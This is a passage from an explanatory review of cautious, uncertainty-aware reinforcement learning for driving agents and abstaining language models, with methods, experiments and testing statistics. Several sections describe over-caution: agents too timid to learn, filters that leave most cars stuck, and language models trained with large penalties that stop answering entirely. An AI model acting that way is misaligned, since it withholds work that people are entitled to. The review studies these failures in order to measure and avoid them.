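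The researchers tested the schedule in two kinds of small environment, with 100 runs for each setting. One was a chain of states where staying at the start earned a reward of 0.005 per step and a distant state offered much more. In a chain of six states, an agent with a fixed quantile level of 10% stayed near the start. In a chain of ten, agents with fixed levels of 30% and 50% also stayed near the start. The agent with the changing schedule reached the far end earlier than one using posterior sampling, a standard method in which the agent picks one plausible model at random and acts as if it were true.

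The other environment was a slippery four-by-four grid with holes that were hard to escape from. A tempting shortcut led into a hole 70% or 90% of the time. Posterior sampling sometimes picked a model in which the shortcut was safer than it really was, so its agent lost more reward than the cautious ones. Among the fixed levels, 30% generally did better than the less cautious 50%, but the more cautious 10% could do worse than 30%. The changing schedule again did better than posterior sampling.

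The exact strength of the schedule mattered little on a version of the grid without the shortcut. Raising δ from 5 to 15 reduced the total reward lost from 297 to 288, or about 3%. Computing time is a larger drawback. In a version with continuous positions and a neural network, each run took about 21 minutes, compared with 5.5 minutes for posterior sampling.

### Too timid to learn

A cautious agent can avoid the data that would show its caution is unnecessary. In the five-model example, an agent with a fixed quantile level of 10% drives slowly. All five models make the same prediction for slow journeys, so these journeys never reveal which model is right. If the road is perfectly safe, the agent keeps scoring 3 points less per journey than it could. This resembles the hot stove effect, but it doesn't require bad luck, since the agent has never crashed.

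Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap, and they show that an agent can fall into it even when finding out would be safe. In their example, an agent can earn a small reward at every step indefinitely, or give up one step's reward to look at another route. What it sees there tells it whether the route is good, and if not, it can go on collecting the small reward. With a small reward of 0.5, a reward of 1 per step at the end of a good route, and a discount factor of 0.9, the options are worth:

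| Choice | If the route is good | If the route is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Never look | 5 | 5 |
| Look, then choose | 8.1 | 4.5 |

If the route has a 90% chance of being good, looking is worth 7.7 on average, and the agent can lose at most 0.5. Yet an agent with a quantile level of 10% never looks. It plans as if its beliefs will never change, so it can't account for how it would act differently once it knew more.

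Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about their real drone. They suggest that a robot with overly pessimistic uncertainty estimates will be "perpetually scared" and never perform well. This may be one reason for the drone's poor final performance. Another may be that their method had no way of actively looking for better strategies.

Small steps make the trap less likely. A car that can only drive at 10 or 50 kilometres per hour learns nothing about 50 by driving at 10. If it can also try 12, and then 14, each speed provides some evidence about the next. RACER's gradual speed limit works this way. A designer could also collect the missing data deliberately, such as by driving fast on an empty test track.

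### Holding pessimism constant

Not every recent method becomes less pessimistic as it learns. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to the policy update instead of the critic. Before each update, the method finds a small change to the policy's weights that would worsen its performance. It computes the update for this worsened policy, then applies it to the original one. The effect is largest for rare actions. In a simple case with one of the paper's settings, a bad action three standard deviations from the policy's average influences the update 30% more than normal, while a good action equally far away influences it 24% less. Actions one standard deviation away have almost the same influence as normal.

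The researchers added this step to several existing methods for safe learning and tested them in four simulated tasks. A small robot had to reach goals or press buttons without entering hazardous areas, and two walking robots had to move quickly without falling. Over five random seeds, the step improved safety, performance or both in every task. It also reduced the least safe episodes, which the original methods did not do consistently. The extra computation lengthened one training run from 85 to 100 minutes.

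A number δ limits how far the worsened policy may differ from the current one. (It is unrelated to the δ in the quantile schedule.) If n independent samples had determined the policy's weights, the worsened policy would correspond to a quantile of plausible performance, with

δ = z²/(2n)

The designer can fix the quantile, so that δ shrinks and the pessimism fades as data accumulates, or fix δ, so that the quantile becomes more extreme as the number of samples grows. With δ fixed at 0.0001, the quantile falls from 33% after 1,000 samples to 8% after 10,000 and about four in a million after 100,000.

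Mani and colleagues prefer the fixed δ. They argue that low pessimism early in training lets the agent explore, and that more pessimism later protects it from dangers it has learned about. The quantile schedule rests on the opposite reasoning. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because successive moments of the same episode are far from independent and nobody knows the true value of n. With a fixed δ, the method worsens the policy by a similar amount at every update. Both options did better than the unmodified method in the researchers' tests, but neither was clearly better than the other. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they recommend reducing δ as experience grows.

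In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control...*, Li and Lee (2026) compared optimism with pessimism in a simulated chemical reactor. Their controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead and uses a learned critic to estimate the costs beyond that. It adds κ standard deviations of the critic's model uncertainty to the estimated cost, so a positive κ makes it cautious. They fixed κ at −3, 0 or 3 and ran each version with five seeds.

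With κ = 3 (the cautious version), the controller's tracking error was on average 81% lower than that of a controller without the critic, and it never rose from one accepted policy to the next. With κ = 0 (neutral) and κ = −3, the error went up and down. But only the cautious version used a screening rule that rejected any new policy with a higher error than the best so far, so its error could not have risen whatever the value of κ. In one run, the neutral version reached an error of 0.39 when the cautious one was at 0.47. To find out whether caution helped, the researchers would need to run all three versions with the same rule. Screening is easy to recommend because it prevents a bad update from replacing a good policy.

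### Models that agree and are wrong

All the methods that become less cautious as their models come to agree share a weakness, because the models may agree on something false. Li and Lee point out that their critic's uncertainty depends on the simulator that produced its data. More simulated runs reduce this uncertainty but can't reveal or correct errors in the simulator.

Suppose that driving fast leads to a crash 0.1% of the time in a simulator with only dry roads, but 2% of the time on real roads, which are often wet. After a million simulated journeys, all the agent's models will estimate the crash rate at 0.1%. At a risk level of 5%, the CVaR of driving fast will appear to be 8 when it is really −30, so the agent will drive fast. Lowering the quantile level would barely change the estimated CVaR, because the models differ so little after that many journeys.

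The designer should therefore treat the agent as inexperienced when it moves from a simulator to a real car, however certain it seems. The speed limit should start low again and rise only with evidence from the real car, for example from a new ensemble trained on real journeys alone. At a risk level of 5%, driving fast is worthwhile only if the crash probability is below 0.15%, and it takes about 2,000 real journeys without a crash to be 95% confident of that.

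## Acting cautiously in unfamiliar situations

However thorough its training, a driving agent will eventually meet something new, such as snow or an overturned lorry. It usually gets no rewards or other feedback at that point, so it can't find the careful action by trial and error, and one mistake may be irreversible. Besides noticing that the situation is new, the agent needs to know which action is cautious there, since slowing down makes sense on snow but could be fatal on a railway crossing.

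No agent can reliably choose well in unfamiliar situations without outside information. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of two untried actions, one leading to permanently high rewards and the other to permanently low ones. If the agent cannot tell them apart from its experience, no learning method can guarantee the right choice. The agent therefore has to extrapolate from the rewards it saw in training, rely on a designer's definition of safety, or leave the decision to someone else.

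### Learning which action is careful

Mohammedalamen and colleagues try to have an agent learn caution from its training rewards alone. In their digit task, the agent can name one of the ten digits or take an eleventh action, which stands for asking for help. A correct answer earns 1, and asking for help always earns 0.25. Nothing in the program marks asking for help as safe. After training, the agent is shown images of letters and clothing.

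The method starts with an ensemble of neural networks that predict the reward for each action. Their predictions are similar for digits but can differ for a picture of a boot. One network might predict a reward of nearly 1 for calling it a 7, and another might predict the same for calling it a 2. Their predictions for asking for help remain similar because the reward for that action never varied in training. As Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain, training tends to favour small weights, so each network learns to output 0.25 for this action regardless of the picture.

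The agent then works out a policy with an algorithm called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation. It starts with a random policy and repeats these steps:

1. Draw N networks from the ensemble.
2. Calculate the reward that each network predicts for the current policy, and keep the k networks with the lowest predictions.
3. Average those k networks' predictions for each action. If an action does better than the current policy, add the difference to a running total for that action.
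4. Update the policy so that it picks each action with a probability proportional to its total.

Suppose the policy currently favours calling the boot a 7. Among 20 networks, at least one will probably predict almost no reward for that answer, so the update shifts the policy towards other actions. The same then happens to the next digit the policy favours. Guessing all ten digits equally often earns an average of only 0.1 under a network that predicts a reward of 1 for one digit and 0 for the rest. Asking for help earns 0.25 whichever networks the agent draws, so the policy gradually shifts towards it.

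The ratio of k to N controls the amount of caution. When k equals N, the agent uses the average prediction. For a fixed ratio and a large N, the method approaches CVaR (the average over a worst fraction) applied to the models, with k/N as the risk level. Consider again the road with five equally credible models, four of which predict an average return of 10 for driving fast and one of which predicts 0. If the agent draws from these five at random, it scores driving fast as follows, compared with 7 for driving slowly:

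| Setting | Score for driving fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 8.0 | Fast |
| 5-of-10 | 6.0 | Slow |
| 1-of-10 | 1.1 | Slow |
| 1-of-20 | 0.1 | Slow |

At 1-of-20, the most cautious setting in the digit task, an agent that worked out a policy for one picture at a time asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters. The letters it tried to name were mostly ones that look like digits, such as O, S and I. It asked for help on at most about 2% of familiar digits. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on about 2% of the clothing pictures and 1% of the letters.

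The agent asked for help much less often when it worked out one policy for all the new pictures together, doing so on only 29% of clothing pictures and 3% to 6% of letters. The algorithm then keeps the networks with the lowest average predictions over the whole set, and a network whose predictions are low on average can still give a high prediction for a particular boot. The more cautious behaviour requires repeating the calculation for each new situation.

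### When no action is obviously safe

A designer could have solved the digit task more simply by detecting unfamiliar pictures and having the agent ask for help. This only works when a safe action is known, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues also built tasks without one.

In one of these tasks, the agent must name a digit, and both the reward and the penalty grow with the number chosen. Choosing 0 earns 1 if correct and loses 0.22 if wrong, while choosing 9 earns 10 or loses 1.22. For a blind guess, all ten choices have the same average of −0.1, but low numbers carry a smaller possible loss. The cautious agents chose lower numbers for clothing than the ordinary agents, without being told that low numbers were safer.

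Another version added a help action that earned 0.05 when a signal showed that help was available and lost 1.22 when it wasn't. With clothing and letters, the cautious agents asked for help far more often than the others when it was available, and when it wasn't, they never asked and chose low numbers instead. However, they were less accurate on familiar digits. When help was available and the agents treated each picture separately, the 1-of-20 agent named 84% of digits correctly and asked for help on 10%, while the 10-of-10 agent named 99% correctly.

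Caution also depended on having enough training data. In a version of the original help task with noisy rewards, an ensemble trained on 600 digits didn't produce cautious agents, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking for help gave a steady reward. With 6,000 digits, the agents were even more cautious about new pictures than with the full 60,000, but they were also more cautious about familiar digits. Agents using the 1-of-20 setting asked for help with familiar digits 9% of the time, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set.

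The last task was a small driving game. The road had two lanes with a ditch on either side, and the car could travel up to three spaces per step but see only two spaces ahead. It earned 1 point for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each space in a ditch, and lost twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. In the test, they could also appear on the road.

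The training data did not show whether an obstacle on the road was harmful. A network that treated it as harmless would predict 3 points for driving over it at full speed, while one that treated it like a ditch would predict 3 − 6 = −3. At a speed of 1, the two predictions would be 1 and −1, so driving slowly has a better worst case. The more cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and were moving at lower speeds when they hit them. Agents that used the average prediction drove at full speed almost all the time.

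The method handles only uncertainty about rewards and assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world. This excludes much of what makes snow dangerous, because a car takes longer to stop on snow than on a dry road. Mohammedalamen and colleagues say that relaxing this assumption would make the problem much harder, since the agent might need to remember everything that had happened so far.

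The algorithm also needs a lot of computation for such small problems. It ran for 100 rounds with up to 20 new networks in each, so the first task alone took 2,000 networks. Each digit experiment took about 50 hours on a graphics processor, and training the networks for the driving game took about 830 hours on an ordinary processor. The current version also stores a separate entry for every state, which is impossible with camera images.

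A more basic weakness is that the agent favours actions whose predicted rewards the networks agree on, whether or not those actions are safe. Suppose that pulling on to the hard shoulder always earned a small positive reward in training because the shoulder was always empty. The networks might learn to ignore the camera image for this action, just as they did for asking for help. They would then all predict a small positive reward for pulling over, even when someone was standing on the shoulder.

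### A filter that tightens when the agent is unsure

A designer who can define danger in advance, for example as coming within a minimum distance of other vehicles, can add a safety filter that changes the policy's action before a self-driving car carries it out. A filter strict enough for unfamiliar situations may stop the car in ordinary ones. To address this, *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents RUDC, a system with a filter that adjusts to the agent's uncertainty.

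The filter uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the car is at a safe distance. Here

h = (distance to the other vehicle)² − (required distance)²

In its simplest form, the filter requires that

change in h over the next step ≥ −λh

With λ at 0.1, h can shrink by at most 10% per step, so the car must approach more slowly as it gets closer. If the policy's action breaks this rule, the filter finds the smallest change in acceleration and steering that satisfies it. The full version also accounts for braking changing the car's speed before it changes the distance.

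RUDC adds a term δ to the left side of the rule, which makes the rule looser when δ is positive and stricter when it is negative. (It also adds a learned correction for errors in the filter's own predictions.) The value of δ depends on the agent's uncertainty σ:

δ = η(A − σ) if σ is below B, and δ = η(A − B) − 2η(σ − B) otherwise

A and B are the 95th and 97.5th percentiles of uncertainty, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that A is 10, B is 12, η is 0.5 and h is currently 20. Ignoring the learned correction, the filter then allows the following:

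| Uncertainty σ | δ | Limit on the change in h |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +3 | May fall by up to 5 |
| 10 | 0 | May fall by up to 2 |
| 11 | −0.5 | May fall by up to 1.5 |
| 14 | −3 | Must rise by at least 1 |

At the highest uncertainty, the car has to move away from the other vehicle. But at typical levels of uncertainty, which occur about 95% of the time, the filter is looser than the standard one. It can even let h fall below zero, so the usual mathematical guarantee of a barrier function no longer applies. The required distance includes a buffer, so a small breach need not cause a collision.

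The uncertainty estimate comes from five distributional critics with random priors. It combines how much their CVaR estimates differ, at a 25% risk level, with the spread they predict within the worst outcomes. The filter therefore tightens in response to both model uncertainty and outcome uncertainty, so it can tighten at a junction that is familiar but unpredictable.

Li and colleagues trained agents to cross simulated intersections without traffic lights. One test used random destinations in ordinary traffic, and another used left turns across denser traffic. They tried two common barrier functions, truncated Taylor and exponential. In the table, "stuck" means the car ran out of time, and a violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules.

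| Filter | Finished, ordinary | Stuck, ordinary | Violations, ordinary | Finished, dense | Stuck, dense | Violations, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Fixed, Taylor | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
| Adaptive, Taylor | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Fixed, exponential | 8.9% | 82.4% | 8.7% | 9.1% | 83.5% | 7.6% |
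| Adaptive, exponential | 91.7% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 87.1% | 4.1% | 8.8% |

Compared with no filter, the adaptive filters roughly halved violations but left a few more cars stuck. The fixed filters almost stopped traffic. The fixed Taylor filter cut the average speed in ordinary traffic to 3.8 metres per second, compared with 7.3 for its adaptive counterpart. In dense traffic, it had fewer violations per attempt than the adaptive version, but it had one violation for every 2.5 completed journeys, compared with one for every 11.

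These fixed filters are weak baselines. Li and colleagues chose the exponential filter's settings to give the fewest violations and tuned the Taylor filter similarly, which favours settings that keep the car still. They don't report a fixed filter that is looser by a constant amount, so the benefit may come from loosening the rule in general rather than at the right moments. Kahn and colleagues ran this kind of check by replacing their drone's measured uncertainty with a constant.

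The study's evidence about unfamiliar situations is more limited. In one example, three crashed cars block the intersection. The agent's uncertainty rises sharply, and the filter makes the car brake and creep round the wreckage. The car speeds up once the uncertainty falls, slows again at a second obstruction, and reaches its destination. The car behaves as intended, but a failure rate can't be estimated from a single run. The dense-traffic test is larger, but it mainly adds more of the kinds of vehicle the agent had already encountered.

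Adjusting the filter gradually may work better than switching suddenly to a backup policy. Recovery RL, which hands control to a separate recovery policy when estimated risk crosses a threshold, got stuck on 42% of ordinary journeys and still had violations on 15%. RUDC is also fast enough for an agent that makes ten decisions a second, since each decision took 22 milliseconds on average and less than 60 at most. For a driving agent, RUDC is currently a more realistic option than k-of-N if the designer can define the danger and the critics can detect unfamiliar situations.

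### Asking an expert

An agent can also hand the decision to an expert with more information. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) let an agent do this during training at intersections in the CARLA simulator. The expert was CARLA's rule-based traffic controller, which has the position of every vehicle, whereas the agent had only a camera, a laser scanner and measurements of its own motion.

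The agent asks an expert for advice when either its model uncertainty or its outcome uncertainty is high compared with recent values. It follows the expert for several steps, so that it experiences a complete manoeuvre, and then can't ask again for a while. The agent stores the expert's actions with its own, and the same reward function scores both, so it can learn when the expert was wrong.

The table shows the share of journeys that agents completed at new intersections without the expert's help. The advice budget is the share of training steps in which the agent could receive advice.

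| Training | Success at 75% traffic density | Success at full density |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67% | 55% |
| One step at a time, 50% budget | 67% | 53% |
| Five steps at a time, 25% budget | 69% | 58% |
| Five steps at a time, 50% budget | 74% | 61% |
| Five steps at a time, 75% budget | 64% | 47% |

Advice helped when it was given in short sequences and took up no more than half of the training. With a 75% advice budget, the agent did worse than with no advice, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on the expert. The improvement of 5 to 7 points is modest given standard deviations of about 3 to 9 points. Running out of time also counted as a failure, so not all of the improvement is a reduction in harm.

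This kind of advice leaves fewer situations unfamiliar when training ends, but the agent has nobody to ask afterwards. The researchers therefore also tested a simple rule for use after training, in which the car brakes to a stop when its outcome uncertainty exceeds the 90th percentile of values from a separate set of journeys. Success at 75% density rose from 74% to 76%, too small a rise to be convincing. The rule also ignores model uncertainty, which should rise when the agent meets something new.

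Plaut and colleagues study an agent that has no prior knowledge and may make irreversible mistakes, but can repeatedly ask a mentor what they would do in the current situation. It asks when the situation is unlike those it has already learned about, and otherwise acts by itself. They prove that, over time, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

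The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and it relies on a measure of that similarity. The upper bound on the gap between agent and mentor, averaged over T steps, shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million times as many with ten. A real agent might do much better than this worst-case bound, but one that uses a camera would still need a compact description of what it sees, because an image has thousands of pixels.

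An agent without a mentor may still have the option of not acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* analyses an agent that can either follow an existing policy, with potentially unlimited losses, or abstain for a reward of zero. The agent acts only within a trusted region, and only where the evidence so far does not point to harm. Its average shortfall approaches zero over time. This result depends on abstaining always being harmless, which is often nearly true when a language model declines to answer a question but not when a car stops on a motorway.

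### Rewarding a language model for abstaining

Suppose that a language model earns 1 for a right answer, loses c for a wrong one and gets 0 for saying that it doesn't know. If its answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is greater than zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With c = 10, it needs to be about 91% sure, and with c = 100, about 99%. The same logic applies to the digit task, where an agent earns 0.25 for asking for help, so it should name a digit only if it is more than 25% sure. The rule is risk-neutral because all the caution comes from the size of the penalty, as with the crash penalty in driving.

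*TIAR* (2026) notes that the common rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer fix the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right, however difficult the questions are. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent set of rewards and adds that they give a model an incentive to abstain below that threshold but do not ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

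Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with this reward. They first tested whether instructions alone would be enough by telling 11 leading models that wrong answers carried penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, even when abstaining on every question would have scored better.

They then trained separate copies of a small model, each with a different penalty, on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table gives results for three of the penalties. The last two columns show the points each copy would earn on 100 problems with a deduction of 1 or 10 points for each wrong answer.

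| Penalty in training | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 91% | 63% | 2.8% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers but lost about one right answer in every 100 problems. Going from 1 to 10 was a much worse trade-off, because the model gave up about seven right answers for each wrong answer it avoided. That is worthwhile if the penalty for a mistake is 10 but over-cautious if it is 5. Each of these three copies does best at the penalty it trained with. This was true of three of the five penalties that the researchers tried on MATH.

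A single model trained on all the penalties worked less well than separate models trained on one penalty each. Mohamadi and colleagues included the penalty in the prompt and varied it during training, but the single model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also notes that a model trained with one fixed penalty generally needs retraining if errors become more or less serious.

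A very large penalty for wrong answers can stop a model from answering at all. The researchers also trained a smaller model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles about 80 steps into training but only 10% by step 300, when it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it eventually abstained on every puzzle. This was probably because it wasn't yet good enough to be 95% sure of any answer, and once it stopped answering, it had no successes to learn from. Similarly, a car that learns to stay parked because of a large crash penalty has no successful drives to learn from.

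In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this collapse, in which a model abstains on nearly everything. They gave a reward of b for abstaining, r for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Their model was initially right 70% of the time when it answered primary-school arithmetic problems, so answering was better on average if 0.7r was greater than b. The model never collapsed when the rewards met this condition, but it did when the reward for abstaining was too high.

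One proposed schedule trains the model first with rewards that clearly favour an attempt, then switches to the intended rewards once the model has improved. It was tested on a logic task in which the model could take a guaranteed reward for an unproved claim or try for a larger one with an honest answer that a checker could verify. The schedule kept the model honest in at least 67% of cases, compared with at most 47% when training used the intended rewards from the start. A designer could try the same approach with abstention by raising the penalty gradually.

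Most of these tests use new questions of a familiar kind, so they are weak evidence of how a model behaves when the subject itself is new. Mohamadi and colleagues did find a similar trade-off when they trained a model on one set of medical questions and tested it on another. But the threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and confidence can be badly wrong on unfamiliar material.

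The value of abstaining also depends on what happens to the question next. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to their most cautious model first, then passed it to the next most cautious whenever a model abstained. With all five models, the system got 90% of the problems right and 10% wrong, because the last model almost always answered. Leaving out that model reduced wrong answers to 6.9% and right ones to 88.5%, with 4.6% of the problems left for a person to solve.

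## Testing whether an agent is cautious or merely slow

An agent that crashes less than another may have learned where to be careful, or it may just drive more slowly everywhere. A designer can find out which by working through five steps:

1. Record crashes, their severity, time-outs, completed journeys and speed separately.
2. Vary the agent's uncertainty while the true danger stays fixed, then vary the danger while the uncertainty stays fixed.
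3. Compare the agent with one slowed by a constant amount.
4. Plot harm against speed for several risk levels.
5. Repeat the test on agents from several training runs.

### What to record

Crash rate and completion rate can each mislead on their own. A crash rate of zero may only mean that the agent has stopped driving. The completion rate would show this, but it doesn't distinguish crashes from time-outs. If an agent finishes 60 journeys out of 100, the other 40 could all be crashes or all be harmless time-outs.

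Crashing early can raise an agent's average speed. Suppose a route has 500 metres of open road, where the car drives at 20 metres per second, and then 500 metres of busy streets, where it drives at 5. The whole journey takes 125 seconds, so the car averages 8 metres per second. A car that drives the same way but crashes where the busy streets begin averages 20. Leaving out unfinished journeys doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average for an agent that crashes on hard journeys then comes mostly from easy ones. A better method is to compare two agents' speeds over the same stretch of road in the same simulated traffic, using only the runs in which both reached the end of that stretch.

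Severity matters because a scrape and a high-speed collision each add one to a count of crashes. The driverless taxi company Waymo reports that, excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of its cars' crashes changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. In a simulator, the simplest measure of severity is the speed at impact. The energy of a crash grows with the square of speed, so hitting a wall at 10 metres per second releases four times as much energy as at 5 metres per second.

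A pass-or-fail test also doesn't measure how much an agent reduces the severity of a crash it can't avoid. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) measured this by simulating conflicts from real fatal crashes. In 16 of these conflicts, Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while a model of an attentive human driver reduced it by 84%.

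### Changing one thing at a time

A cautious agent responds to its situation, so the designer has to change the situation and see whether the agent drives differently. Danger and uncertainty often increase together, as they do on snow, but a test that changes both at once can't show which one the agent is responding to.

An experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) holds the danger fixed. A simulated car can take a long, safe detour or a short route through three hazardous cells. The short route has a higher average reward but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, or about 10% per cell if the cells are equally dangerous. The agent learns from a fixed dataset that covers ordinary cells well but contains only k observations of each hazardous one. If a cell has a 10% crash probability, five observations of it will include no crash 59% of the time, making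 the cell look harmless.

Both agents in the comparison used CVaR. One used only its best estimate of the crash probability and was unsafe until it had enough observations of the hazard. The other accounted for a set of plausible probabilities and behaved safely for every k. An agent that always took the detour, whatever the data, would also have passed this test. To rule that out, the designer could make the three cells harmless and give the agent plenty of observations. A cautious agent should then take the short route.

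In a driving simulator, the designer could vary uncertainty alone by leaving lorries out of the training data, then testing the agent in traffic where lorries replace some of the cars but move in exactly the same way. The designer could vary danger alone by using only familiar vehicles and shortening the gaps between them. An agent that is merely slow will drive at the same speed throughout. One that reacts only to novelty will slow down for the lorries but not for the short gaps. A cautious agent should slow down for both and speed up again when neither is present.

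An agent's response to faulty sensors is harder to test this way. Hiding the car ahead makes the agent's observations less reliable, but it also makes fast driving more dangerous. The designer can separate the two effects by hiding only vehicles that can't affect the agent, such as those on the far side of a central barrier.

### Comparing with a slower agent

To test whether their drone was slowing down in the right places, Kahn and colleagues replaced its measured uncertainty with a constant. A similar check works for any agent. The designer reduces every speed the risk-neutral policy outputs by the same percentage, chosen so that the slowed policy's journeys take as long as the cautious agent's.

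Suppose that half of a route is clear and half is dangerous. A car driving at 15 metres per second crashes on 4% of its drives along the dangerous half, and the crash probability is proportional to the square of its speed there. A cautious agent drives at 15 on the clear half and 9 on the dangerous half, so it crashes on 1.44% of drives. A car that takes the same total time at a constant speed drives at 11.25 and crashes on 2.25%. Of the cautious agent's 2.56-point improvement over the fast car, 1.75 points come from driving more slowly on average and only 0.81 from slowing down in the right place. If we compared the agent only with the fast car, we would attribute the whole improvement to caution.

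One matched pair of agents tests only one level of caution. The designer should train agents at several risk levels, such as 100%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and plot each agent's harm against its travel time. The same plot should include a second curve for the risk-neutral policy slowed by 10%, 20%, 30% and so on. If the cautious agents do less harm for the same travel time, they are slowing down where it helps. If the two curves coincide, risk-sensitive training has worked no better than a speed limit. Where the cautious agents' curve becomes flat, lowering the risk level further adds delay without reducing harm, which is over-caution. The plot should also show the share of time-outs at each level, since a stuck car has no travel time.

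### The statistics of rare crashes

If an agent completes n test episodes without a crash, the highest crash rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an agent completes 60 episodes without crashing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is 4.9%. An agent that crashes in one episode in 21 could pass such a test without crashing. Ruling out a crash rate above 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 episodes without a crash, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

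A perfect record means even less if the designer has picked the best of several agents on the same test. If ten agents each crash in 5% of episodes, there is a 38% chance that at least one will complete 60 episodes without crashing. The designer should choose the agent on one set of episodes and report its results on another.

CVaR is harder to measure than a crash rate, because it uses only the worst episodes. *RiSE-Drive* (2026), a planner that compares possible paths for a car, estimates it by averaging the lowest αM of M sampled outcomes, rounded up. At a risk level of 5%, a test with 60 episodes is left with three. In the choice between two speeds, driving fast has a 2% chance of a crash and a true CVaR of −30. A test with 60 episodes would give one of these estimates:

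| Crashes in 60 episodes | Probability | Estimated CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10 |
| 1 | 36% | −23 |
| 2 | 22% | −57 |
| 3 or more | 12% | −90 |

Almost a third of the time, driving fast would appear to beat the certain 7 from driving slowly. If none of the 60 episodes contains a crash, resampling them to calculate an error bar does not help. With 6,000 episodes, the estimate for driving fast would usually be within about 7 points of −30.

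Comparing two agents takes even more data. In the example above, the designer would need about 4,300 drives along the dangerous road with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between crash rates of 1.4% and 2.3% at the usual 5% significance level. The designer can reduce this number by running both agents through the same simulated traffic, or by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then weighting the results back to normal frequencies.

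*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* takes selective testing further by estimating a driving system's accident rate from 118 chosen 15-second cases, weighting some more than others. This takes far less testing than driving billions of miles, but the estimate depends on the weights and can't account for hazards left out of the test.

### Variation between training runs

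Running more test episodes reduces the uncertainty about one trained agent, but it does not show whether the same method would produce a similar agent again. In the experiment with invisible cars, the uninformed agent finished 35 of its 60 mixed episodes and the informed agent finished 20. If both were equally likely to finish, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time, so test noise is an unlikely explanation.

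But the experiment had only one training run per agent. Suppose the completion rate varied between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Two agents trained the same way would then differ by 25 points or more in almost a quarter of comparisons. With one run per agent, we can't tell whether the actual standard deviation is larger or smaller than 15 points.

The designer should therefore treat each training run as one data point, however many episodes it was tested on. With three runs per method, every run of one method would beat every run of the other by luck one time in ten. With five runs each, the chance falls to about 1 in 126. The designer should also report the worst run separately, because a method that produces four careful drivers and one reckless one has an acceptable average.

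### Human drivers as a reference level

None of these tests determines how much caution is enough. One benchmark is human driving, which researchers have used both to measure people's attitudes to risk and to model what a careful driver would do.

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) asked ten people in a driving simulator to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car carried on, accelerated or slowed down (30% probability each), or changed lanes (10%). The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They practised for a minute, then drove for one minute to provide data for the model and another to test its predictions.

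The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer each driver's attitude to risk from their driving. They assumed that each driver tries to minimise the worst average cost across a set of plausible probabilities, and estimated both the set and the driver's costs. Some participants followed very closely, as a risk-neutral driver would. At the other extreme, one stayed about six car lengths behind on average. For this driver, the estimated set gave the leading car a 50% to 85% chance of slowing down, when the true chance was 30%. The model predicted this driver's following distance about 22% better than a risk-neutral model did.

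A designer could try to turn this into a risk level. CVaR at about 35% would also let a probability of 30% rise to 85%, but it would apply to each manoeuvre rather than to a whole journey. The match isn't exact, because the plausible set for CVaR always includes the true probabilities and this driver's set did not. The driver may simply have overestimated how often the leading car slowed down. Singh and colleagues also found signs that the model had overfitted its one minute of data. People may also take risks in a simulator that they would avoid on a road, because nobody gets hurt.

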